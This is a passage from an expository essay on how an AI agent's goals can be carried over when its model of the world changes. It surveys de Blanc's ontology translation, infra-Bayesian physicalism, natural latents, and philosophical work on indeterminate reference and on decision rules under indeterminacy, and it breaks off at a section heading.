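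The translation is a stochastic map, φ, from the new ontology to the old. For each state s of O₁, φ gives a probability distribution over the states of O₀. The new utility is the average of the old utilities under that distribution:

U₁(s) = the sum, over every old state o, of φ(o given s) × U₀(o)

De Blanc wants φ to come as close as possible to a perfect correspondence between the models, and to depend only on their structure, not on the labels of the states. He fits φ jointly with a second map from the old states to the new, which he calls φ⁻¹ although it need not be a true inverse. Suppose the agent wants to predict what will happen in O₁ if it moves right. It can predict this directly, or it can translate its current state into O₀ with φ, predict the result there, and translate that result back with φ⁻¹. If the maps are good, the two predictions will be close.

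De Blanc compares the predictions for every action and in both directions, and he also checks that a state and its translation lead to similar sensor readings. He measures each mismatch by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the sum of p × log(p/q) over the possible results, where p is the probability from the direct prediction and q the probability from the translated one. The divergence is zero when the predictions agree. The best pair of maps has the smallest total divergence.

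He tried the method on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four places. The agent can move left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, at the right end or at neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five places. De Blanc used a hill-climbing program, which improves a map by small steps, and started it from random maps. It stopped at several different solutions. The best map from ten runs was:

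| | New place 1 (left end) | New place 2 | New place 3 | New place 4 | New place 5 (right end) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old place 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Old place 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
| Old place 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
| Old place 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The right end of the new corridor corresponds to the right end of the old one, so it has a utility of 1 and every other place has 0. This agrees with de Blanc's intuition about what the agent should do. He allowed that one might conceivably want the agent to stand one step short of the end, since the corridor is longer than the agent had thought.

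### The place in the middle

New place 3 corresponds to either old place 2 or old place 3, each with a probability of about one half. This makes no difference to de Blanc's agent, because both old places had a utility of zero. But if its goal had been to stand in old place 2, new place 2 would have a utility of 1, new place 3 about 0.5, and new place 4 zero.

It is tempting to read the 0.5 as a credence, as if the agent did not know which of the two old places it was in. But an agent that is ignorant of a fact could in principle learn it, and this agent may already know that the corridor has five places and that it is standing in the third. There is nothing more to learn about which old place it is "really" in, because the four-place corridor never existed. The even split comes from the symmetry of the two corridors. If one swaps left and right in both, the total divergence stays the same,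 so any reason to match the middle with old place 2 is an equally good reason to match it with old place 3. (The small difference between 0.503 and 0.496 is probably an accident of the search.)

The probabilities are therefore a non-arbitrary measure of resemblance, but using them as weights on value is arbitrary. Averaging makes sense for an agent that will turn out to be in one place or the other. But if a place resembles both, the designers could just as well decide that it counts fully as old place 2, or that it doesn't count at all.

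The designers' decision affects what the agent does. Suppose the agent can either stay in new place 3 or take a gamble with a 0.6 chance of ending in new place 2 and a 0.4 chance of ending at the right end. If the designers chose to average, the agent takes the gamble, because the gamble is worth 0.6 and staying is worth 0.5. If they decided that the middle counts fully, the agent stays.

Because φ depends only on the structure of the two models, it contains no evidence about what the designers would have said if they had known about the fifth place. Treating the 0.5 as a credence about that fact therefore doesn't support the factual reading.

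De Blanc planned for the programmer to translate the goal into every candidate ontology before switching the agent on. The agent can then average utilities over ontologies in the ordinary way, because the translated utilities are averages of old ones and so are in the same unit. Because they are averages, they also can't exceed the utility of the best state in the old ontology, whatever the agent discovers about the world. If it discovered that its corridor led to a palace, it could not prefer any room of the palace to the right end of the corridor.

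De Blanc called his method ad hoc and said it would take too much computation for large ontologies. He also left open what to do when the agent's sensors change.

### Matching a description

In Hibbard's proposal, the agent learns its ontology before matching its goal to it. The agent infers the most probable model of its environment from its actions and observations, then computes utility by averaging over the states that the model might be in. The designers don't know in advance what the model will contain, so they supply a specification for the agent to match to something in the model. If the goal is to keep a man named John Smith healthy, the specification might include his name and address, a description and some photographs.

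An agent of this kind has a reason not to deceive itself. In one of Hibbard's two worked examples, a variable in the environment keeps its value for four steps and then takes a random one, and the agent scores 1 whenever it predicts the value correctly. If it observes the variable, it is right on three steps out of four and on the fourth half the time, for an average of 0.875. If it replaces its readings with false ones, its average falls to 0.5, because the goal concerns the variable and not the reading. This reason disappears once the agent has an accurate model of a fully deterministic world, because it then gains nothing from observing.

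Under this proposal, the ontologies need to share only some structure that fits the specification. The wording of the specification can settle the question about heat. "A weightless fluid that flows from hot bodies to cold ones" fits nothing if heat is motion, while "whatever melts the ice in a calorimeter" fits something on either theory. If nothing fits, Hibbard says, the agent either fails or keeps learning in case it finds a match. He accepts that the approach won't work in every environment, but he expects designers to know enough about the physical world to write specifications that fit. For an agent that is still undecided, a more important limitation is that Hibbard's design uses only the most probable model, so an ontology with a credence of 0.4 may have no influence on what the agent does.

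### Events instead of complete worlds

*An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* (Demski, 2020) questions the assumption that utilities belong to complete physical descriptions of the world. On that assumption, an agent that cares about beauty or consciousness needs a utility function that can detect them in a list of particles. Demski prefers a framework that goes back to Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker, which assigns utilities directly to events, such as the house being warm tonight. The agent doesn't need to be able to describe a complete world, and its utilities can concern tables and chairs as directly as quarks.

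The values of events have to fit together. If an event can come about in exactly two ways, its value must be the average of their values, weighted by how probable each is given the event. Suppose that a cold house is worth 0 to an agent, a warm house is worth 10, and a house warmed by a fluid is also worth 10. Given a warm house, the agent's credences are 0.7 in the fluid and 0.3 in motion. The value x of a house warmed by motion must then satisfy

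10 = 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × x

so x is 10. The agent may have valued warm houses long before it had any theory of heat, and that attitude now fixes the exchange rate between the two theories.

However, the numbers only have to be consistent with each other. An agent that finds it cares only about the fluid can set x to 0, lower the value of a warm house from 10 to 7, and be just as consistent. For the agent to keep the 10 and infer x, somebody has to decide that the everyday event itself matters, whatever its physical explanation.

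In a review of Demski's post, the AI researcher Vanessa Kosoy called the framework a hint of a solution at best. A complete solution would have to specify the language in which the agent forms its propositions and explain how the agent revises their values as it learns.

### Computations

*Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (Kosoy and Appel, 2021) proposes another shared domain by attaching value to the computations that a universe runs, whatever the universe consists of. The paper rejects supplying every theory of physics with a map to one fixed ontology of value, an approach much like de Blanc's. Once a hypothesis includes such a map, it takes few extra words to add a strange law about the objects that the agent values, such as a law that a constant of nature doubles if all the paperclips are red. An agent that favours simple hypotheses would take such laws too seriously.

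A computation can be as simple as multiplying 7 by 9 or as complex as a particular brain's response to a particular stimulus. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (Ogren, 2025) explains what it means for a universe to run one. A universe runs the computation 7 × 9 if every way of assigning results to computations that is consistent with the universe's physical history gives the same result for 7 × 9. If some give 16 and others 42, nothing in that universe depends on the result, so nobody there has ever worked it out or arranged 63 objects in a 7 by 9 grid.

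Each of the agent's hypotheses combines a set of physical states with a joint belief about physics and computations. An operation called the bridge transform turns this into a belief about which computations the universe runs. The agent can then discard the physical states, which differ between hypotheses, and average the remaining beliefs, weighted by each hypothesis's prior probability. Its loss function (a utility function with the sign reversed) depends only on the results of computations and on which of them run, so it applies to every theory of physics without translation.

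The agent's beliefs here are sets of probability distributions, and the agent prepares for the worst distribution in the set. Kosoy explained in the AXRP podcast episode *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022) that she developed this "infra-Bayesian" approach for cases in which one cannot assume that the agent's hypotheses include the true environment. The bridge transform fails with ordinary probabilities, because more or less every program then counts as running.

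In a comment on *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, Kosoy says that the framework solves the ontology problem with the assertion that computations are the correct ontology. This still leaves a lot to the designers of an agent that wants diamonds, who first have to choose a theory of physics in which "diamond" has a definition. They could define it by its large-scale properties or by its molecular structure, and the two definitions might pick out different substances in another universe, as on Twin Earth. Kosoy and Appel say that neither choice is the right one and that it is a matter of definition. The agent then values the computations that simulate the chosen physics with diamonds in it, so a sufficiently detailed simulation of a diamond is as good to it as a diamond. Ogren draws a similar conclusion about people, that it doesn't matter whether a brain or a supercomputer runs the computation.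 This view is much stranger for diamonds than for minds, where many would accept it.

The original framework also limited what an agent could want. The bridge transform could never rule out that the universe was running further computations, and Kosoy and Appel showed that an agent therefore had to regard a universe that runs more computations as at least as good. So the destruction of everything was always the worst outcome. Kosoy and Appel found this odd, since people can imagine worlds that are worse than nothing. Ogren's version removes the restriction by using a different bridge transform. Ogren considers the lack of a theory of how such agents learn to be the largest remaining gap.

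### Concepts that survive a change of ontology

Two ontologies may also share a concept without anyone arranging it. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) prove a theorem about when this must happen. They imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, with different models of the same environment. Each model explains the agent's observations with a latent variable, which the agent infers but does not observe. Alice wants a guarantee that, whatever model Bob has, her latent variable is a function of his, so that anyone who knew the value of his could calculate hers.

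The theorem rests on two assumptions. First, Alice and Bob make the same predictions about two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂. Second, once the value of either agent's latent variable is known, X₁ provides no further information about X₂. Wentworth and Lorell call this mediation. Under these assumptions, Alice has her guarantee if and only if her variable also satisfies redundancy, which means that one can work out its value from X₁ alone and from X₂ alone. A variable that satisfies both mediation and redundancy is a natural latent.

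Redundancy is sufficient because X₁ and X₂ both contain the value of Alice's variable, and Bob's variable must contain all the information X₁ and X₂ share. It is necessary because Bob could use either X₁ or X₂ as his latent variable, so Alice's variable must be calculable from each.

Their example of a natural latent is the temperature of a gas in equilibrium. Any one portion of the gas is enough to determine the temperature almost exactly, and given the temperature, the detailed states of two well-separated portions are approximately independent. If the quantum ontology of de Blanc's temperature-keeping agent makes the same predictions about the separate portions and explains how they are related, it must contain something from which the agent can calculate the old temperature, even if it doesn't include atoms. The agent can then apply its old utility function to the result and keep the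 old unit.

The conditions are demanding, and some pairs of observations have no natural latent. The theorem tolerates small errors in mediation and redundancy. But in the discussion of the LessWrong version of *Natural Latents*, one of the two researchers acknowledges that the theorem does not always tolerate small disagreements in the predictions, although a variant does. This matters because people often adopt a new ontology because it predicts something better.

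The theorem also does not determine what an agent should value. *Why Care About Natural Latents?* (Wentworth, 2024) argues that the inputs to human values are latent variables in people's models of the world, not low-level states of the universe. If such an input is a natural latent, it can be translated into a new ontology, but people may then value it differently. Suppose that the fluid and motion theories agreed on every calorimeter reading and that the quantity of heat translated perfectly between them. An agent that values only a fluid could follow the translation and still set c to 0. One commenter on the LessWrong version adds that people often care about things that typical sensors do not determine even approximately.

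The theorem also doesn't single out a scale. The square of the absolute temperature satisfies the conditions as well as the temperature does, since anyone who knows one can calculate the other. But an agent that maximizes the square may choose differently. Suppose it can have 300 kelvin for certain or an even chance of 200 and 390. The gamble's average temperature is 295, so an agent that maximizes temperature will refuse it. The average of the squares is 96,050, compared with 90,000 for the certain option, so an agent that maximizes the square will accept. Telling an agent only to maximize whatever the two ontologies share therefore doesn't give it a utility function.

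## The case that the goal itself is indeterminate

The externalist's rule for assigning utilities, U(w) = the amount of R(w) in w, works only if the agent's term refers to exactly one thing in each world, and some terms don't. The people who used a term may never have met a case that separates two things that are distinct in a later ontology, so nothing they said or did favours either as the referent. Then even a full description of the world doesn't settle how much of the desired thing it contains.

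### Newton's "mass"

The philosopher Hartry Field gave the best-known example in *Theory Change and the Indeterminacy of Reference* (1973). Newtonian physicists attributed a single quantity, mass, to every body, but two quantities in Einstein's theory of relativity fit that name. Rest mass, also called proper mass, is the same however fast a body moves. Relativistic mass is a body's momentum divided by its velocity, and it increases with speed. At 60% of the speed of light, a body with a rest mass of 1 kilogram has a relativistic mass of 1.25 kilograms. The Earth orbits the Sun at only about a ten-thousandth of the speed of light, so its two masses differ by about five parts in a billion, and Newton had no reason to choose between them.

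Newton's theory also leaves open whether "mass" referred to relativistic mass or rest mass. Newtonians held that momentum is mass times velocity, which is true only of relativistic mass, and that a body's mass does not depend on how the observer is moving, which is true only of rest mass. The word can't have referred to nothing, because Newton clearly said some true things about mass. Schloeder recounts in *Do Kind Terms Denote Kinds?* that Field rejected all three options and concluded that Newton's word partially referred to both quantities.

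On Field's account, a sentence containing such a word is true if it is true on every candidate referent, false if it is false on every one, and otherwise neither. "The Sun has more mass than the Earth" is true, because the Sun has more of both quantities. Each of the two Newtonian principles is neither true nor false, because each holds for one quantity and fails for the other. But their conjunction is false, because no single quantity satisfies both. Newton's theory was therefore wrong, although one cannot say which principle was the mistake.

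Field returned to the subject in *Indeterminacy, Degree of Belief, and Excluded Middle* (2000), using the older term "heavier than". Before Newton, nobody distinguished mass from weight, and people used the term almost entirely for things on the surface of the Earth, where an object with more mass also weighs more. A 3-kilogram rock on the Moon has three times the mass of a 1-kilogram rock on the Earth but only about half the weight, so in the pre-Newtonian sense there is no fact about which is heavier. A 10-kilogram rock on the Moon, however, would be heavier than the Earth rock in that sense, because it has both more mass and more weight.

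Newton distinguished mass from weight, but his term "mass" was still indeterminate in a way he could not have described. Field infers that today's terms may be indeterminate in ways that only future physics will reveal. If so, an agent cannot show that its goal is determinate just by checking that it can apply the goal to every case it currently recognizes.

### One name for two minerals

The history of the word "jade" shows the same thing outside physics. According to the American Museum of Natural History's *"Jade" By Any Other Name*, Spanish conquistadors in the sixteenth century learned of a stone that Mesoamericans wore to cure colic. They named it *piedra de la yjada*, "stone of the loin", which a French misprint turned into *jade*. By the mid-seventeenth century, Europeans had forgotten the original stone and applied its name to carvings arriving from China. The French chemist Damour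 analysed one kind of jade, nephrite, in 1846. According to the gemmologist Richard Hughes, Damour later found that some intensely green stones were chemically different, and in 1863 he named them jadeite.

Putnam used jade as an example of a word whose original samples included two minerals, so that it had always referred to both. LaPorte (2004) disputes this kind of history in *Natural Kinds and Conceptual Change*. According to Levy's review of the book, LaPorte holds that the Chinese word for jade applied only to nephrite for thousands of years. When jadeite arrived, carvers immediately realized that it was a different mineral, but after some debate they called it jade anyway. Like Putnam's visitors to Twin Earth, they had found a familiar-looking material with a different composition, but they made the opposite choice about what to call it.

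Levy doubts that the example refutes Putnam. Chinese speakers distinguish the two minerals at least sometimes, so calling both "jade" may be no more significant than calling koalas "bears". This doubt about the word is reasonable, but a collector who had wanted jade all his life would still have had to work out whether a jadeite bowl was what he wanted, and his past purchases, all nephrite, would have fit either answer.

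### Pointing at a sample

Externalists hold that samples fix what a word refers to. The philosophers Michael Devitt and Kim Sterelny pointed out that any sample belongs to many kinds at once. An echidna is also a monotreme (a mammal that lays eggs), a mammal and a vertebrate. If somebody points to an echidna and names "that kind of thing", the pointing does not determine which kind they have named. This is called the qua problem, from the Latin for "as", because the question is whether the speaker names the animal as an echidna or as a mammal.

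One solution is to add a description. LaPorte notes that when Henry Fairfield Osborn published the name *Tyrannosaurus rex* in 1905, he specified that it named the species to which a certain fossil belonged, so it could not refer to dinosaurs in general or to big things. Philip Kitcher and Kyle Stanford proposed that speakers also rely on foils, which are things they recognize as not belonging to the kind. Schloeder describes a proposal by J. T. Reinikainen that requires no description. On this view, a name attaches to whatever property explains most of the features the speaker noticed. Being a cat explains an animal's whiskers, hunting and looks, whereas being a vertebrate explains much less.

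Such proposals rule out most of the unwanted candidate referents. LaPorte accepts a version of the causal theory of reference and doesn't think the qua problem refutes it. But he argues that a good deal of indeterminacy remains, because researchers often find several plausible candidates that nobody could have anticipated when the name was introduced. An added description can't exclude them if its own words are indeterminate in the same way.

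### Discovering or deciding

In 1913, Frederick Soddy reported that ten places in the periodic table contained more than forty substances, which differed in atomic weight but could not be separated by any chemical method. One of them was Radium G, the end product of radium's radioactive decay. It was chemically indistinguishable from ordinary lead, but its calculated atomic weight was 206.0 rather than 207.1. Saying that "lead" names an element would not have settled whether Radium G was lead, because the discovery had made it unclear what counts as one element.

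Soddy predicted that such end products should be lead, but elsewhere that year he described inseparable substances as distinct elements. He also reported that his colleague Alexander Russell took Radium G to be a different element. Schloeder finds that chemists used both ways of speaking for about a decade before they settled on "isotopes" of a single element, and finds no trace of a debate over which was correct. The chemists seem to have chosen the more convenient one.

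LaPorte argues that many conclusions about natural kinds are decisions of this sort. In the 1990s, some biologists came to believe that guinea pigs were more distantly related to mice and rats than primates are, and declared that guinea pigs were not rodents. In LaPorte's view, they could equally have kept guinea pigs among the rodents by giving up the requirement that rodents form a single branch of the evolutionary tree, and neither conclusion would have been factually wrong. (Schloeder notes that current taxonomies appear to count guinea pigs as rodents again.) People also made different choices about gem names. "Topaz" once applied only to yellow stones, and people extended it to blue stones with much the same structure, but they kept "ruby" for red stones even though some stones of other colors have an identical structure.

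The choice has limits. In Levy's example, biologists could have decided either way on whether whales are fish, but could not have decided that whales are rodents.

A defender of fixed reference can reply that Soddy's contemporaries may have ignored a right answer because they had more important concerns. Schloeder answers that disregarding a fact for convenience would have been bad science. That seems too strong, since chemists who redefine "lead" can still state every fact about Radium G in their new vocabulary. Schloeder argues more convincingly that it is hard to think of any data that could have shown Russell was wrong.

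### Carbon-14 and chimpanzees

Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, an article on a website about AI alignment, applies questions of this kind to goals. It describes a hypothetical machine that aims to turn as much matter as possible into diamond. The goal seems to have an exact definition, since the amount of diamond is the number of carbon atoms bound to four other carbon atoms. But suppose its designers knew about atoms but not nuclei, and the machine then discovers that every carbon atom has a nucleus with six protons and that the number of neutrons varies. Carbon-14 has eight neutrons and carbon-12 has six, so carbon-14 is heavier, but it forms the same chemical bonds. The machine has to determine whether a carbon-14 atom counts toward the amount of diamond.

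More physics won't settle whether carbon-14 diamond counts toward the machine's goal. The machine may already know the mass of carbon-14, the strength of its bonds and how long it takes to decay. The decay could be a reason to prefer carbon-12 if the machine wants its diamonds to last, but it doesn't determine whether carbon-14 diamond counts while it exists. The designers weren't thinking of neutrons when they wrote "carbon", so their intentions may not determine this either.

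The article draws a parallel with the question of whether a chimpanzee is a person, meaning something to care about a great deal. People are used to valuing whole human minds, but minds have parts, and a chimpanzee has some of them. Its brain has a similar architecture to a human one but a smaller frontal cortex. It can empathize and reason about means and ends, but it has no recursive language, in which phrases can contain other phrases of the same type. Someone who values persons could know all this and still not know whether that value extends to chimpanzees.

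Arbital concludes that redrawing a category around newly discovered parts settles a question of value, but not that the question had no answer beforehand. To establish that, one must also show that nothing in the agent's existing attitudes, including how it would reason about new cases, favours one answer. This is easier to believe of the diamond machine, which may have nothing to go on except a definition that its designers wrote without knowing about neutrons. A person can think further about why persons matter, and many people would say that they were trying to find out whether chimpanzees matter rather than inventing an answer.

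### A set of utility functions

We can represent an indeterminate goal by a set S of utility functions instead of a single function. Each function in S is an admissible sharpening of the goal because it agrees with everything that was settled about the goal. The agent still has ordinary credences about the world, so it can calculate each act's expected utility on every U in S.

Act a is determinately better than act b if and only if a has a higher expected utility than b on every utility function U in S. If a has the higher expected utility on some of these functions and b on others, neither act is determinately better.

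Suppose the diamond machine can run one of three processes, whose products it knows exactly. The quantities are invented, and each unit contains the same number of atoms:

| | Carbon-12 diamond | Carbon-14 diamond | Value if only carbon-12 counts | Value if all carbon counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Process A | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Process B | 4 | 14 | 4 | 18 |
| Process C | 3 | 5 | 3 | 8 |

A and B are both determinately better than C, but neither is determinately better than the other. They are not equally good either. If they were, adding one unit of carbon-12 diamond to A would make it better than B. But A would then score 11 on both functions, which is still more than B's 4 on one and less than its 18 on the other, so neither would be determinately better.

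The definition doesn't require a common scale for the functions in S, because it never compares values from different functions. Doubling every value in the last column wouldn't change the verdicts.

Even when a goal is indeterminate, evidence about the world can make one act determinately better. Suppose that, for the agent that values heat, a unit of motion-heat is worth between 0.5 and 1 units of fluid-heat, and nothing determines the exact value. Burning the wood is then determinately better if the agent's credence in the motion theory is below about 0.21, and running the friction machine is determinately better if that credence is above about 0.35. Between those thresholds, as at the original credence of 0.3, neither act is determinately better. The agent may therefore have a good reason to study physics, even though physics won't settle what motion-heat is worth.

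Which acts are determinately better than others depends heavily on which functions are admissible. One candidate for the diamond machine counts only carbon atoms that have no parts, since its designers may have believed that no atoms have parts. In a world where atoms have nuclei, this function gives every outcome a value of zero. If it belonged to S, no act would be determinately better than another in that world. Field's reason for denying that Newton's "mass" referred to nothing also counts against admitting this function, since the function implies that nobody has ever owned a diamond.

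This view differs from Dewey's proposal, in which an agent assigns a probability to each utility function in a pool, because it has no credences over S. Field's later paper describes how an agent's beliefs might reflect the difference. Suppose the machine has found its designers' notes but not yet read them. It gives a probability of 0.3 to the notes settling that carbon-14 counts, 0.1 to their settling that it doesn't, and 0.6 to their leaving the question open. In Field's model, its degree of belief is 0.3 that carbon-14 counts and 0.1 that it doesn't. Ordinary probabilities for a statement and its negation add up to 1. These add up to 0.4, and the missing 0.6 measures how far the machine regards the question as indeterminate. The machine is still fully certain that carbon-14 either counts or doesn't.

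If the machine reads the notes and finds nothing relevant, both degrees of belief fall to zero. It then has no weights for averaging the last two columns of the table.

### Whether there is a hidden answer

The philosopher Timothy Williamson holds that every such case has an answer, even if nobody can know it. On this view, called epistemicism, the machine's problem would again be ignorance. Field states Williamson's argument using the question of whether Joe, a moderately wealthy man, is rich. Applied to the machine, the argument starts from the premise that carbon-14 either counts or doesn't. If it counts, that is a fact, and if it doesn't, that is a fact too. So there is a fact either way.

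Field accepts the opening step, which is a law of classical logic, but rejects the two conditional steps. He thinks that calling something a determinate fact means more than that it is so, though it is hard to explain what more it means. Philosophers often define "determinately true" as "true on every admissible interpretation", but this definition is circular because an admissible interpretation is one that is not determinately wrong. The set S has the same problem. Field replies that nobody can define "not" in simpler terms either, and that describing how people reason with a concept is enough. On his account, part of regarding a question as indeterminate is thinking it misguided even to speculate about the answer.

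Field also objects that epistemicism erases a distinction science needs. Hendrik Lorentz and Einstein agreed that no observation could show whether two distant events were absolutely simultaneous. Lorentz thought there was a fact about it and Einstein thought there was not, and nearly everyone has taken this to be a real disagreement. Field finds it incredible that the question of whether Joe is rich should be like one about the inside of a black hole, which has an answer that nobody can reach.

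Williamson argues that we cannot know the answers because the boundary of a word depends on exactly how people use it. Slightly different use would have moved the boundary without changing anyone's opinion about where it lies, so anyone who named the right place would have been lucky. This explanation is at least coherent for carbon-14, because the designers' use of "carbon" might have very slightly favoured one reading.

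Epistemicism is much less convincing when the candidates are perfectly symmetrical. Field borrows an example from Robert Brandom, in which an isolated community develops the theory of complex numbers and writes the two square roots of −1 as "/" and "\\". Nothing determines which of these corresponds to our *i*, because exchanging *i* and −*i* throughout mathematics leaves every truth unchanged. No detail of the community's use could favour one translation, even slightly. The middle place in de Blanc's five-place corridor is similar. An epistemicist would have to say that one of the two old places is the correct match for it, although nothing makes it so.

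Even if epistemicism is true, it may not help the machine much. Let q be the machine's credence that all carbon counts. Process B then has an expected value of 4 + 14q, so the machine should choose B over A if q is greater than 3/7, or about 0.43. But if nobody can know whether all carbon counts, no experiment will bring q much closer to 0 or 1. The machine would be uncertain about a fact, but unlike Bostrom's machine, which could open its sealed envelope, it would have no way to learn that fact.

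### Whether nature favours one candidate

David Lewis proposed instead that if several properties fit people's use of a word equally well, the word refers to the most natural of them. Philosophers call this reference magnetism. More natural properties mark real similarities between things and appear in the fundamental laws. If reference magnetism applies to goals, an agent could discover what it values by learning more about the structure of the world.

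The proposal gives a plausible answer about carbon-14. The number of protons in a nucleus explains how an atom bonds, and bonding gives diamond its hardness and structure. Extra neutrons hardly affect bonding. "Carbon" would therefore refer to the element, and process B would be better than process A.

Mass is a less clear case. The physicist Matt Strassler argues that rest mass fits the structure of space and time in Einstein's theory and that relativistic mass does not. For example, he points out that a body's relativistic mass, which is its total energy divided by the square of the speed of light, often differs from its resistance to acceleration. Petkov, in *On Relativistic Mass*, defends relativistic mass as an equally genuine quantity. Brown (2007), in *On the concept of mass in relativity*, reports that physicists increasingly use "mass" for rest mass alone, after a debate about which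 definition is more logical and less confusing to beginners. Those reasons for adopting a definition don't show what Newton meant. If rest mass is the more natural quantity, Lewis's theory implies that Newton was referring to it and was wrong about momentum.

Norton (2010), in *Dense and Sparse Meaning Spaces*, reaches a similar result without using a ranking of properties. He argues that a word keeps its referent through a change of theory if the world contains no other good candidate nearby, much as a bag of coins that weighs slightly more than ten coins must still contain ten. He counts "mass" as such a case because a slow body such as the Moon has practically the same mass in Newtonian and relativistic theory. Papineau (1996), in *Theory-Dependent Terms*, likewise holds that the definitions of theoretical terms are imprecise but that this does not normally make their reference indeterminate.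 Both may be right about most scientific terms. But Newton's use of "mass" could not distinguish the two masses because they nearly agree at low speeds. An agent that valued mass would have to distinguish them as soon as it could accelerate things to high speeds.

Chimpanzees are a harder case for Lewis's proposal. Empathy, planning and language are separate abilities, and at least some of them come in degrees. The human species has a fairly natural biological boundary, but someone who values persons may think species is irrelevant. If none of the other possible boundaries is clearly the most natural, the proposal leaves the goal as indeterminate as before.

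People also sometimes keep a less natural category on purpose. Someone buying a ruby wants a red stone and will not accept a blue one just because its structure is nearly the same. Lewis could accept this, because he gave weight to use as well as to naturalness, and the buyer's use clearly favours red. But then naturalness can determine the referent only where the agent's own attitudes don't oppose it. The chimpanzee question is difficult because those attitudes conflict with one another.

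## How to choose when the goal is indeterminate

The diamond machine has to run some process even when neither A nor B is determinately better and it has no credences for averaging over the two readings of "carbon". The philosopher J. Robert G. Williams has proposed rules for agents in this position.

### Alpha and Omega

Williams (2014), in *Decision-Making Under Indeterminacy*, uses the Cabinet, a device imagined by the philosopher Peter van Inwagen. A man named Alpha enters it, and someone we call Omega comes out. The Cabinet disrupts its occupant's body and mind just enough to make it indeterminate whether Alpha is Omega. Readers can choose the amount of disruption that fits their own theory of personal identity. Alpha cares only about what happens to himself, now and in the future.

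Before Alpha enters the Cabinet, a broker offers him an investment. If he puts in about 100 dollars, Omega will receive thousands. If he refuses, he can spend the money on a party. Williams gives Alpha's life up to the Cabinet a utility of −100, and adds 100 for further years of life, 100 for riches and 10 for the party. The years and riches add nothing if they go to somebody else.

| | Alpha is Omega | Alpha is not Omega |
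|---|---|---|
| Invest | +100 | −100 |
| Refuse | +10 | −90 |

Suppose first that Alpha faces a different machine, which gives him a real 50 percent chance of survival and otherwise replaces him with someone else. Investing then has an expected utility of 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × (−100) = 0, and refusing has an expected utility of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−90) = −40, so he should invest. Investing yields 90 more utility than refusing if he survives and 10 less if he doesn't, so it is the better choice whenever his chance of survival is above 10 percent.

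In the original Cabinet, Alpha may know where every particle will end up. No further fact settles whether he survives, so in Williams's view nothing corresponds to the two weights of 0.5.

The columns already share a scale, since a party is worth 10 in both. Alpha lacks only the weights to combine them, and normalization would not supply those. Lockhart's rule, for example, would treat the gaps of 90 and 10 as equal, so Alpha would lose information about the stakes and still have two columns to combine.

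### Caprice and Randomize

Williams imagines many duplicates of Alpha, all given the same offer. They would be treating Omega as a stranger if they all refused to invest however large Omega's reward, and as themselves if they all invested however small it was. They might instead invest only when the reward passed some threshold, as people do with ordinary risks. Williams argues that this pattern requires either epistemicism or a theory on which truth comes in degrees. Someone who rejects both is left with one pattern, where some duplicates invest and others refuse the same offer. The argument assumes that identity is what matters in survival, which the philosopher Derek Parfit denied. Williams presents the argument as a motivation for his rules, not as a proof of them.

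Under the first rule, which Williams calls Caprice after the philosopher Brian Weatherson, an act is permissible if and only if it has the highest expected utility on at least one sharpening. Alpha may therefore invest or refuse. But Caprice would also allow every duplicate to invest, so Williams adds a second rule, Randomize. An agent should choose at random, giving each act a chance equal to the proportion of sharpenings on which it is best. If Alpha is Omega on half of the sharpenings, he should have a 50 percent chance of investing.

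That proportion is not a credence, because an agent with a credence of one half in survival would always invest at these stakes. If Omega's reward were ten times larger, such an agent would find investing even more attractive, but Alpha's chance of investing under Randomize would not change, because the best act on each sharpening would stay the same.

Unlike Caprice, Randomize requires a way to measure proportions of sharpenings, and there may be more than one. For example, if the agent that values heat has a credence of 0.3 in the motion theory, and its goal leaves the value of motion-heat, c, indeterminate between 0.5 and 1, then running the friction machine is best when c is above about 0.62. If the agent spreads the sharpenings evenly over values of c, its chance of running the machine should be about 76 percent. If it spreads them evenly over 1/c, the number of units of motion-heat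 that equal one unit of fluid-heat, it should be about 61 percent. Williams allows for a designated measure over the sharpenings, but an indeterminate goal may not come with one.

### Choices that add up to a loss

Suppose Alpha invests, and the broker then offers him half his money back if he cancels the contract. The refund would pay for a mediocre party, worth 5. Accepting it gives Alpha +5 if he is Omega and −95 if he isn't, while keeping the investment gives him +100 or −100 respectively. Accepting is best on the sharpening where he isn't Omega, so Caprice permits it. But if he invests and then accepts the refund, he ends up 5 units worse off on both sharpenings than if he had refused to invest at the start. If he randomizes afresh at each step with even chances, he will do this a quarter of the time.

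Williams's solution is to keep a scoreboard of sharpenings. Whenever an agent acts, it crosses off those on which the act was not best, and it chooses its next act using only the rest. Once Alpha has invested, only the sharpening on which he is Omega remains, so he must turn down the refund. The same procedure would make the heat agent's goal more precise. If it runs the friction machine when its credence in motion is 0.3, it crosses off every value of c below 0.62. From then on, running the machine is determinately better whenever that credence is above 0.3, whereas before it had to be above about 0.35.

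The scoreboard also helps explain why people feel pressure to classify neighboring color patches alike. Suppose there are 99 borderline patches running from red to orange, and 100 places where the boundary could fall. Someone who has already called the first 90 patches red has ten possible boundaries left, and the next patch is red on nine of them. Under Randomize, that person has a 90 percent chance of calling it red, compared with 9 percent for someone who starts with that patch. However, people who switch to "not red" often go back and relabel earlier patches, which Williams acknowledges his model doesn't easily explain.

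Sarah Moss defends Caprice in "Time-Slice Epistemology and Action under Indeterminacy" (2015). She holds that what is rational for someone to do at a given time depends only on their state of mind at that time. If Alpha is still undecided when the broker returns, his earlier investment does not rule out taking the refund. The two choices together leave him worse off, but neither is irrational. In *On choosing how to choose* (2023), Pettigrew reports the similar idea that a person's choices at different times can together lose money without the person being irrational at any of those times.

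Moss's view may be right about whether to criticize Alpha for taking the refund. But Alpha could foresee the loss before he invested, which would give him a reason to prevent it. Anyone designing an agent that must act repeatedly on an indeterminate goal would have the same reason.

### Elga's objection

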